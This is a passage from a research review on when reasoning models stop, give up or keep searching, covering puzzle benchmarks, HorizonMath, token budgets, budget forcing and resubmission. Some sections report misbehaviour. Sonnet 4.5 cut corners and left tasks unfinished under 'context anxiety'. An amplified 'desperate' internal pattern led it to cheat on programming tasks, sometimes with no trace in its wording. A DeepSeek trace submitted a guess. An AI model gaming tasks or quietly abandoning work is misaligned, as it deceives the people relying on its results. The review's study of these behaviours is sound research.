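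Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted attempts at these puzzles as failures. Giving up early is the right response to an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

### A replication with shorter answers

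Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split Tower of Hanoi into a series of requests, each asking for a fixed number of moves from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

The total number of tokens fell on the larger puzzles, but a run that goes wrong at the first request ends early and so uses fewer tokens. The average per request is a better measure, and it also rose while the model could solve the puzzle and dropped once it couldn't. Each answer had the same length, so output limits can't explain that drop. This is the best evidence that the decline in Apple's study was partly real, though it comes from one model and ten trials per puzzle size.

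In another version, two copies of the model took turns making moves and shared a record of the game. Token use stayed high on puzzles they couldn't solve. In most trials, the copies kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. The same model can therefore stop early or continue too long on the same puzzle, depending on the harness.

On solvable versions of River Crossing, puzzle size was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Token use can therefore rise and then fall as puzzles get larger simply because the difficulty does.

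### Other puzzles and newer models

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported a similar drop before Apple's study, but only in one model. It tested models on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. Token use by o3-mini peaked on grids of about 100 squares, the largest that any model solved, and fell on larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B-Preview showed no such peak. If difficulty alone caused the drop, all three models should probably have shown it.

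Newer results on a wider range of puzzles mostly show token use continuing to rise as the puzzles get harder. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, including Tents. The table gives average output tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
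| GPT-5 | 4,200 (84%) | 10,200 (70%) | 17,300 (58%) | 19,900 (6%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,300 (70%) | 19,000 (45%) | 23,100 (21%) | 23,600 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,700 (77%) | 20,600 (53%) | 27,000 (45%) | 36,800 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,600 (77%) | 29,700 (56%) | 43,800 (41%) | 61,300 (1%) |

None of these models used fewer tokens on the hard puzzles than on easier ones, even though they solved very few of the hard ones. However, Qwen3's token use had nearly levelled off, and a decline could start beyond the hardest level tested. With only four difficulty levels, token use could also have peaked within the last one without the averages showing it.

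On problems that models can solve, token use tracks difficulty fairly closely. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2's token use on simple computational problems grew in proportion to problem size at every effort setting, with near-perfect accuracy. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with people doing arithmetic and found that the models generally used more tokens on the kinds of sums that took people longer. Any decline in token use starts beyond this range, at a point that seems to vary by model.

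### Underthinking

A model can also give up on one approach after another while continuing to work on the problem. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this underthinking: leaving a promising line of reasoning before finishing it. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and used another model to mark each real change of approach. Both models switched more often on harder problems. Underthinking runs are usually long, since wrong answers used, on average, more than three times as many tokens as right ones and contained about five times as many switches.

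Frequent switching could also mean that the model has no good idea to pursue. To tell the difference, Wang, Liu and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer. If T is the length of a wrong response and T̂ is the length up to the end of its first promising approach, the underthinking score is the average of

$$1 - \frac{\hat{T}}{T}$$

over all wrong responses. A response with no promising approach scores zero, because the model never had anything worth keeping. In one example, the model had a workable idea within 411 tokens, switched away from it and wrote another 7,270, for a score of 0.95.

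The judges found at least one promising approach in more than 70% of wrong responses, but that figure is unreliable. In a check on 90 examples, they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad approaches. If their errors were independent, a response with six bad approaches and no good ones would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved, and many responses contained far more than six. The judges were also given the correct answer, so they may have approved ideas that the original model couldn't have finished.

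A better test is to reduce the switching and see whether accuracy improves. Wang, Liu and colleagues lowered the probability of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each approach, which made the odds of choosing one about 20 times lower. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's use of switching words fell by more than half, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Switching too soon seems to have made QwQ miss some answers, but in DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, it seems to have been mostly a result of being stuck.

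*SmartSwitch* (2025) later found that abandoning approaches too soon was also linked to harder problems and wrong answers in other models. It counted any approach of under 100 tokens as abandoned too soon, which is a crude rule because fewer than 100 tokens are often enough to show that an idea won't work.

### HorizonMath

Puzzles and school competitions have known answers, and models may have met similar problems in training. HorizonMath avoids much of this by using problems that were mostly unsolved when its authors collected them. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe the 2026 version, which has 113 problems in four levels:

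- Level 0: ten problems that people have already solved
- Level 1: unsolved problems that known techniques can probably crack
- Level 2: unsolved problems that need significant new ideas
- Level 3: problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough

The authors assigned the levels by their own judgement. A program can check the answer to every problem, even if nobody knows how to find it. Many problems require an exact formula for a number, which the program compares with a high-precision value, usually to 20 digits. Others require an object that beats the best published result, or one that nobody has yet found. A language model also checks that a formula is genuine and doesn't just encode the known digits.

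Most models made one attempt per problem at their highest effort setting. The open models could write up to 128,000 tokens. The table shows average output tokens on failed runs.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
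| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |

From level 0 to level 3, average token use fell by 27% for Opus 4.6, 31% for DeepSeek and 36% for Gemini. GLM's fell by 9%, and Kimi's rose by 5%. The open models' averages are all below two-thirds of their limit, so many of their failed runs must have ended before reaching it.

Much of the decline depends on a few runs, though. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek each solved three of the ten level 0 problems, so their level 0 figures each average only the seven failed runs. About two-thirds of each model's total drop comes between level 0 and level 1. Leaving out the successes also raises the level 0 figures, because successful runs were short. When all runs are counted, the drop from level 0 to level 3 is only 12% for Opus 4.6 and 13% for DeepSeek, so the decline seems real but modest.

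Failed runs were still longer than successful ones on average for every model with a published comparison. Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens when it failed and 43,800 when it succeeded. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a bigger gap for the same model, which was translating logic into a form that software can check. The median failure used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median success. The paper treats this as strong evidence that more thinking wouldn't help. But a problem can take longer because it is harder, and some of those runs may have stopped just short of an answer.

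### More switches and a guess

The models also changed approach more often on the harder HorizonMath problems. Wang, Motwani and colleagues measured this by counting keywords, which they could do only in open models, whose full reasoning is visible. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

| Model | Switches per 1,000 tokens, level 0 | Level 3 | Tokens between switches, level 0 to level 3 |
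|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.81 | 860 to 550 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 3.00 | 960 to 330 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 3.41 | 690 to 290 |

The models were not just repeating themselves. A loop detector found loops in 1.0% of DeepSeek's responses, 0.9% of GLM's and none of Kimi's.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues suggest that models abandon each approach sooner on hard problems and so use less effort overall. DeepSeek's results fit this, but Kimi's don't, because it switched approaches most often at level 3, where it also used the most tokens. As with underthinking, abandoning an approach early and ending the run early seem to be separate behaviors.

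In one of its traces, DeepSeek gave up on finding a formula for the volume of the space around a knot. It tried one combination of special functions after another, but none matched the known value. It then wrote, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something," and submitted another combination, which it called a guess. The trace also contains hints of time pressure, although neither the problem nor the instructions included a time limit.

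### Why spending might fall

The most natural reading of that trace is that the model gave up early, since it had no solution and apparently had plenty of tokens left. However, it had already tried many formulas without success, and the trace contains no sign that it was getting closer. It could have admitted failure, but the task required a program that returned an answer, and a wrong guess scored no worse than an admission of failure.

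Stopping may also have been sensible. None of the five models in the token table solved any problem above level 0, so a few thousand more tokens would probably have made little difference. GPT-5.4 Pro found new results only at level 1, where it also used the most tokens, 51,200 per problem compared with 26,900 at level 3. Spending the most tokens where success is most likely would make sense. But a drop of 12% or 13% seems too small if the other models were judging their chances well. Opus 4.6 still used 73,900 tokens on the average level 3 failure.

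How models are trained could explain why they differ so much on the same problems. A model trained with a length cut-off may learn to finish near that length whatever the problem. That would fit both the sense of time pressure in DeepSeek's trace and the peak that appeared in o3-mini but not in DeepSeek-R1. Familiarity may also matter. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did worse on River Crossing than on much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles because their training included fewer examples of it. Without details of how each model was trained, both ideas are guesses.

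The levels may also contain different kinds of problem. If the answer is a formula, the model can test dozens of short guesses against the known digits, and each "maybe" it writes can count as a switch of approach. A single approach may take thousands of tokens when the answer is a large mathematical object. If one level has more formula problems than another, token use and switching rates will differ between them even if the model is equally persistent on both kinds.

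### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would use a single kind of problem that can get harder without needing a longer answer. For example, the tester could choose values for 50 variables, write logical constraints that those values satisfy, and ask the model for values that satisfy them all. The tester then knows that a solution exists, and a program can check the model's answer instantly. If the model still uses fewer tokens as the constraints get harder to satisfy, neither answer length nor a changing mix of problems can explain the drop.

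The tester would then let the model stop by itself many times at each difficulty, and make a random half of the failed runs continue. If the continued runs solve the problem about as often per token as runs did just before the model stopped, the model was stopping too early. If they almost never solve it, stopping lost few solutions. The tester would pick the runs at random because those a model continues by itself may already have been going well.

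Whether giving up early is a habit learned in training could be tested by training two copies of an open model on the same problems, one with a cap of 8,000 tokens and the other with 64,000. If the first copy stopped much sooner on hard problems but succeeded as often as the second when made to continue, the cap would have changed when the model gives up without changing its ability to solve them.

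The closest test so far of whether continuing would help is the two-agent version of Tower of Hanoi, in which the model kept working but mostly cycled without making progress. But that setup also did worse than a single model on small puzzles, so it doesn't show what the single model would have gained by continuing.

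## Whether a larger budget moves the stopping point

Raising a token cap that is hidden from the model affects only the runs that would have reached the old cap. Announcing a larger budget changes the model's initial input, so it can affect the whole run, including when the model gives up.

### What a higher hidden cap can do

A model that doesn't know its cap behaves the same way for the first million tokens whether the cap is 1 million or 10 million. In the competing-risks notation, the hazards h₁ and h₂ don't depend on the cap. Raising the cap from B₁ to B₂ therefore raises the success rate by

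$$F_1(B_2) - F_1(B_1) = \int_{B_1}^{B_2} S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du \;\le\; S(B_1),$$

where S(B₁) is the share of runs still going at the old cap. If 95% of runs have already ended by then, even an unlimited budget can't add more than five percentage points.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school arithmetic problems with its thinking mode off, raising the cap on its output in steps.

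| Cap (output tokens) | Runs cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Raising the budget from 256 to 512 tokens added 40 points out of a possible 59. Raising it from 512 to 1,024 added about 1 out of a possible 3. Raising it further can add almost nothing, although the model still gets 7% of the problems wrong.

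The actual gain can be far below this ceiling, as it was for Model E on Cybench. Most of its failed attempts had reached the limit, yet doubling the limit barely helped.

### How runs with large budgets ended

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how runs ended on their five main benchmarks, where the caps ranged from 5 to 30 million total tokens. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

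| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated an answer | No feedback: used up budget | Oracle feedback: solved | Oracle feedback: repeated an answer | Oracle feedback: used up budget | Failures with oracle feedback that used up budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
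| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 39% |
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | none | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

(On HealthBench, only full marks counted as solved, and no run got them.)

Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Whenever a model submitted three or more times without using a tool in between, the harness sent those submissions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ended the run if it judged them equivalent. On the two software benchmarks, a model can't change code without using a tool, so the check only ended runs in which work had already stopped. On FrontierMath, the check also counted submissions with tool use between them, so it may have ended some runs while the model was still calculating.

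A model that repeats an answer without feedback may be right. The no-feedback figures include runs that had already submitted a correct answer, although McFadyen and colleagues describe these figures as covering unsolved runs. The figures with oracle feedback are better evidence of giving up, because in those runs the model resubmits an answer after being told it is wrong.

Feedback also reduced the share of TerminalBench runs that used up the budget, from 34.5% to 13.2%. Part of the difference is probably due to runs in which the model had solved the task but kept working because nothing confirmed that it had. If so, when a run without feedback is logged as "budget exhausted", the model may have already solved the task.

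The last two columns show that, with oracle feedback, removing the cap without changing anything else could add at most 13.2 points on TerminalBench, 5.0 on FrontierMath, 4.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The real gains would be smaller. If the TerminalBench curve kept rising as fast as it did near the cap, doubling the cap would add about 3 points, so roughly a fifth of the unfinished runs would succeed.

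The models probably weren't told their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues reproduce the prompt that followed each unsuccessful submission, and neither it nor the feedback messages mention a token budget. A model that repeated itself after 2 million tokens therefore probably wasn't trying to finish within its budget, but the experiment can't show whether it would have searched longer if it had been told it had 8 million left.

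### Agents with a broken search tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what happens when an agent knows its budget, which they set in actions instead of tokens. Their agents answered questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. At each step, the agent could search a small collection of paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its final answer, with at most eight actions per question.

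Zhang and colleagues simulated failures by having the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions. They used six settings: the tool always worked in one, never worked in another, recovered after one, two or three failures in three more, and failed from the third result on in the last. At each step, they also copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the latest result was useful. The original run continued without the question, so asking it didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

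The seven agents tested were four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, an open model trained specifically to search, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 5. Every agent whose judgments were recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an answer on only 1 of 284, although it got 114 of those 284 right when the harness made it answer at that point.

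In these runs Zhang and colleagues hid the cap of eight actions, and the prompt didn't mention that an unanswered question counts as wrong. They then disclosed both facts, allowed the model to answer from memory, and added a running count of the actions left. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters now mostly answered, but they tended to wait until the eighth and final action. When the tool was permanently broken, 51% to 79% of their answers came on that action.

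When Zhang and colleagues told these models they had 16 actions instead of 8, their median answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many tool calls and were no more successful. Qwen3-32B's stopping point moved only slightly, from around the sixth action to the seventh, but it still made 46% more tool calls and did no better.

Announcing a budget at all did help. Averaged over all six settings, success rates rose from 19% to 33% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 26% to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 45% to 46% for Qwen3-8B and from 51% to 58% for Qwen3-32B. Permission to answer from memory accounts for little of this, because on its own it changed success by less than 3 points in either direction. A model told that it will score zero for giving no answer has a reason to answer before its actions run out, whether it has 8 or 16.

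However, a larger budget can't help much when the search tool is permanently broken, because eight more useless results won't help a model find the answer, and it could have answered from memory much earlier. The settings in which the tool recovered are not much better tests, because it recovered after three failures at most, with several actions still left. A fairer test would have the tool recover after, say, ten failures, so that only an agent with the larger budget could benefit from waiting.

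### Stopping by the clock or by the evidence

The success rate alone can't reveal whether an agent stopped because of its budget or because of what it had found. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. In one group of runs, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. Their measure is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t \left[P_t(\text{answer} \mid \text{all useless}) - P_t(\text{answer} \mid \text{an earlier useful result})\right],$$

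where t is the number of results so far and the weights w depend on how many runs there are to compare at each step. If an agent stops at a fixed step or just before the deadline, Δ is zero. If a long run of useless results makes it more likely to stop, Δ is positive. A negative value means that it stops more readily when it has found something useful, which can be perfectly sensible.

For the four general-purpose open models, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02 with the hidden cap and between −0.20 and 0.00 with the announced budget. None of them stopped more readily as useless results accumulated. The smaller models still waited for the deadline when they lost 0.05 points for each tool call. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly responded to the evidence without prompting, but it still used all eight actions on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

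Zhang and colleagues then had the harness remove every action except the final answer after five consecutive useless results. For the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised average success by 3 to 10 points, and the agents answered at the same step whether their budget was 8 or 16 actions. But in an extra test where the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule ended the search just before the tool would have worked and lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 points.

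### Requests for a certain amount of thinking

Verma tried a gentler form of announced budget, asking the model in the prompt to keep its thinking under a certain number of tokens. Verma tested two Qwen3 models on school arithmetic problems again, this time with thinking on.

| Requested limit (thinking tokens) | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-8B correct | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
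| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Each model tended towards its own typical length. Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token limit on 82.5% of problems and the 1,024-token limit on 15.7%. Verma counts the low average length at the 1,024-token limit as a failure to follow the request, but a request to stay under 1,024 tokens doesn't require using them all. Accuracy didn't improve with the larger limits, which is unsurprising because the models nearly always solve these problems.

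One number makes these results easier to compare. If the budget goes from B₁ to B₂ and the typical stopping point from T₁ to T₂, let

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(T_2/T_1)}{\ln(B_2/B_1)}.$$

A value of 0 means the stopping point stays the same when the budget grows, and 1 means it moves in proportion to the budget. The table includes GPT-6 Astra's results from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who asked agents to work for a set time.

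| Model and test | Change in announced budget | Change in stopping point | ε | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8B models, broken search tool | 8 to 16 actions | 8 to 16 actions | 1.0 | no gain |
| Qwen3-32B, broken search tool | 8 to 16 actions | about 6 to 7 actions | 0.2 | no gain |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 256 to 1,024 tokens | 433 to 735 tokens | 0.4 | no gain |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, arithmetic | 256 to 1,024 tokens | 397 to 565 tokens | 0.3 | no gain |
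| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | typically 16 times as long | about 12 times as long | 0.9 | rose on 23% of tasks |

An announced budget can move the stopping point, but how far depends a lot on how the operator presents it. The 7–8B models had a running token count and a penalty for missing the deadline. Verma's prompt contained only a request, and models can't reliably count their own tokens.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the arithmetic was too easy for more thinking to help and a broken search tool made the other questions nearly impossible to research. Many of Astra's tasks were also either too easy or nearly impossible. None of these tests focuses on the most interesting case, a hard problem that the model sometimes solves but usually abandons.

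### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

A model can also stop early because it is wrong about its budget. Cognition ran into this in September 2025, when it adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Devin, its AI software engineer. The model raised Devin's scores by 12% on Cognition's own tests. But it behaved so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design, according to Marcu (2025) in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*.

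In Fortune, Nolan (2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*) reported Cognition's finding that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions to finish as it got close to the limit of its context window. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks incomplete because it wrongly believed it was running out of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave very precise figures.

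As a remedy, Cognition enabled a version with a 1-million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, which Nolan reports restored the model's normal behaviour. Because the model's standard window was also 200,000 tokens, the usable space stayed about the same and only the model's estimate of it changed. The case is therefore useful evidence that a model's estimate of its budget can cause it to stop early. However, it is one company's experience with one product, and Nolan doesn't report how many tasks the model abandoned before or after the change.

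Training may be the cause. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, suspected that Anthropic had built the habits of Claude Code, its coding harness, into the model. A model whose history was often compacted during training might learn to write summaries before that happened. This is only a plausible guess.

Anthropic took a more favourable view when it released Sonnet 4.5, writing that awareness of token usage "helps prevent premature task abandonment". This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cognition's complaint that the model got the count wrong, because an accurate count should make a model less likely to quit early when it has plenty of tokens left. It isn't clear why Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake, since Anthropic's system gives it the exact figure.

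Anthropic's *Context windows* explains how this works. The system adds the size of the context window to the start of the prompt and, after each tool call, a line with the number of tokens used and left, such as 35,000 used and 165,000 remaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these messages. Most newer models don't, including Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1 and every Opus model from 4.7 on. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change.

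So a tester can hide the token budget and still leave the model with a countdown to a different limit. AISI's capture-the-flag tests, which included Sonnet 4.5, had a budget of 50 million tokens. If AISI ran Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's standard interface, the model would have seen after each command how much of its 200,000-token context window remained, but nothing about the 50 million. If it stopped early, it could have been responding to the context window limit rather than the budget.

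### Budget controls for newer models

For most of its newer models, Anthropic instead offers a countdown that the operator sets, called a task budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a soft hint that the model may exceed if stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. It works alongside two other controls:

| Control | What it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
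| Task budget | the whole run, across many requests | gives the model a running countdown to pace itself by |
| Effort setting | each step | sets how thoroughly the model reasons |
| Maximum tokens | the output of one request | cuts the response off at the limit |

A task budget counts new text once, including thinking, tool calls and tool results, and doesn't count earlier history again when the operator resends it. In the earlier example, an agent used 8.1 million total tokens over 100 calls. If its history grew steadily to 160,000 tokens, a task budget would count only about 160,000, roughly a fiftieth of the total. An operator who copied a budget from a test that counts total tokens would therefore announce a far larger limit than intended.

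A model given too small a budget may refuse a task, cut it down drastically or stop with a partial result. Anthropic gives the example of a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the system accepts, for a coding task that should take hours. It advises operators who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before they change anything else. To choose a starting budget, it suggests measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without one and starting near the 99th percentile, the level that only 1 task in 100 exceeds.

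Bookkeeping mistakes can have the same effect. An operator can tell the system how many tokens remain. This is necessary after compaction, when the count would otherwise reset to the full budget. But if the operator lowers that number on every request and also resends the whole history, the countdown falls too fast and the model stops early. In a log, the model would appear to quit with much of its budget unused.

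### What happens when tokens run low

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5, which they labelled "desperate", that became active when the model recognised it was using up its token budget. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model took more shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of this in its wording. The label doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Because the researchers strengthened the pattern themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often a low token count leads to cheating in ordinary use.

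The same article describes a small test of Sonnet 4.5 on five short tasks, mostly in coding. In one condition, the author set a hidden cap of 250 output tokens. The model wrote at its normal length, and the cap cut it off in 82% of runs. Only 56% of runs met every requirement, and some of the incomplete ones may have been scored too generously. In another condition, the author told the model that about 500 tokens remained, although the real limit was 8,000. All of those runs succeeded. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the model's plan was about 35% shorter relative to the code with the false warning. The hidden cap did not change this ratio.

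The success rates can't be compared fairly, because the runs with the announced budget had a token limit 32 times as large. Each condition also had only ten runs per task. But the difference in planning makes sense, since a model can only adapt to a limit it knows about. On these short tasks, announcing a tight budget made the model more concise without making it give up, whereas Cognition saw unfinished work in long coding sessions. A short answer can often be trimmed to fit, but a long search that ends early may miss the solution.

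Operators can also try announcing no limit. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who runs research at Cognition, recalls telling Claude Fable 5 before going to bed to keep working until he woke up. He found it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. He says earlier models tended to stop after stating the first plausible cause of a fault.

This is a customer story on Anthropic's own website, and nobody ran the same task without the instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the request and how much from a better model. The request also doesn't always work. The slightly newer Fable 5.1 usually stopped far short of the longest times that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested.

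## Whether making a model continue raises its success rate

A model that is told its token budget still decides when to stop. A more direct way to test whether models quit too soon is to make them continue and count how many more problems they solve. Researchers have done this in several ways, from adding one word to a model's thinking to refusing to end a run until the agent shows evidence that it has finished.

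Unless someone knows which answers are wrong, any such intervention also puts the right ones at risk. Suppose that a share p of runs are right when the model first tries to stop. If continuing fixes a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, the success rate changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

If half of a model's runs are already right, making it continue raises the success rate only if the chance of fixing a wrong answer is higher than the chance of spoiling a right one. If 90% are already right, the chance of fixing a wrong answer must be more than nine times as high as the chance of spoiling a right one. Continuing should therefore suit hard problems, where fewer runs are right to begin with, provided that the chance of fixing a wrong answer is not close to zero.

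### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simplest method, budget forcing. When the model produces the marker that ends its thinking, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counted the r's in "raspberry", got two and tried to stop. After the "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

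They tried this on s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Gemini model. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems. It rose by 3 points on 198 graduate-level science questions and by 0.4 points on 500 MATH problems. The AIME gains levelled off by the sixth blocked attempt to stop, and blocking too many could send the model into a loop.

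Two extra problems are weak evidence, and a larger test gave worse results. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied budget forcing to three models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The software blocked up to 20 of a model's attempts to stop, within a limit of 32,000 output tokens. Each score averages 128 samples per problem, so chance affects the results much less. The table shows accuracy without and with forcing.

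| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% to 24.6% | 23.6% to 19.9% | 33.9% to 33.4% | 19.2% to 17.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% to 50.1% | 40.5% to 35.1% | 50.7% to 47.8% | 37.9% to 36.6% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% to 70.2% | 52.8% to 52.6% | 55.6% to 56.8% | 51.5% to 51.9% |

As forcing lengthened the smallest model's average AIME response from about 17,000 thinking tokens to 25,000, its accuracy fell steadily. On one geometry problem, this model reached the right answer, 113, after 9,287 tokens. It confirmed the answer the first two times the software made it continue. The third time, it reopened settled steps and changed its answer to 15. *The Markovian Thinker* concludes that budget forcing doesn't suit this family of models. That goes a little too far, since the largest of the three models gained slightly on three of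 the four tests.

Other papers from 2025 also found mixed results. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* reported that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that the answer barely changed on most problems. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, forcing the model to continue made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and sometimes hurt a 70-billion-parameter one, so forcing isn't necessarily safer with a bigger model. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that accuracy rose at first and then fell, and attributed the early gains largely to more varied answers rather than better reasoning.

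When making a model continue doesn't help, the choice of word doesn't seem to be the reason. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained for the purpose. Where "Wait" already helped, the new token improved accuracy by up to 4 points over the unforced model, but it brought no significant benefit where "Wait" didn't help.

Forcing a model to continue seems to help more when it lets the model finish incomplete work. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Tarunokusumo and Cunha, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic with between 1 and 16 thinking steps. Accuracy rose with the number of steps and levelled off just below 70%. But each step allowed only 256 tokens, and in one version of the model, 75% of single-step responses reached that limit, so much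 of the gain probably came from finishing the first attempt rather than reconsidering it.

*The Markovian Thinker* introduces a method called Delethink for extending unfinished runs. The model thinks in windows of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each window, the software keeps the problem and the last few thousand tokens of thinking, discards the rest and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model finishes, so the method can't turn a finished correct answer into a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 with Delethink, compared with 54.4% without it.

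Delethink also raised the accuracy of a model trained with a 24,000-token limit by nearly 4%, although that model's ordinary thinking had levelled off near the limit. The paper suggests this may be because the model only ever sees a short text, so it behaves as if it had plenty of room left. That would fit Cognition's experience with Sonnet 4.5, which stopped rushing once it had a context window much larger than it was allowed to fill.

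*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still cites the s1 result as a sign that even crudely making a model keep thinking helps, but it leaves open whether the method would work better on a model trained with reinforcement learning. The results from the DeepSeek models above don't answer this question, because those models learned by imitating R1. Outsiders can't easily test the method on the leading closed models either, because they don't control those models' thinking tokens.

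### Submitting again

Treating an agent's submission as just another step is equivalent to blocking the end marker. McFadyen and colleagues did this on all five of their main benchmarks. The first submission shows roughly where the model would otherwise have stopped. The table compares success at that point with success at any later submission. The fifth column is calculated from their results.

| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Wrong first answers later corrected, with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
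|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 18% | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 27% | 14 / 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 34% | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 33% | 12 / 13 |

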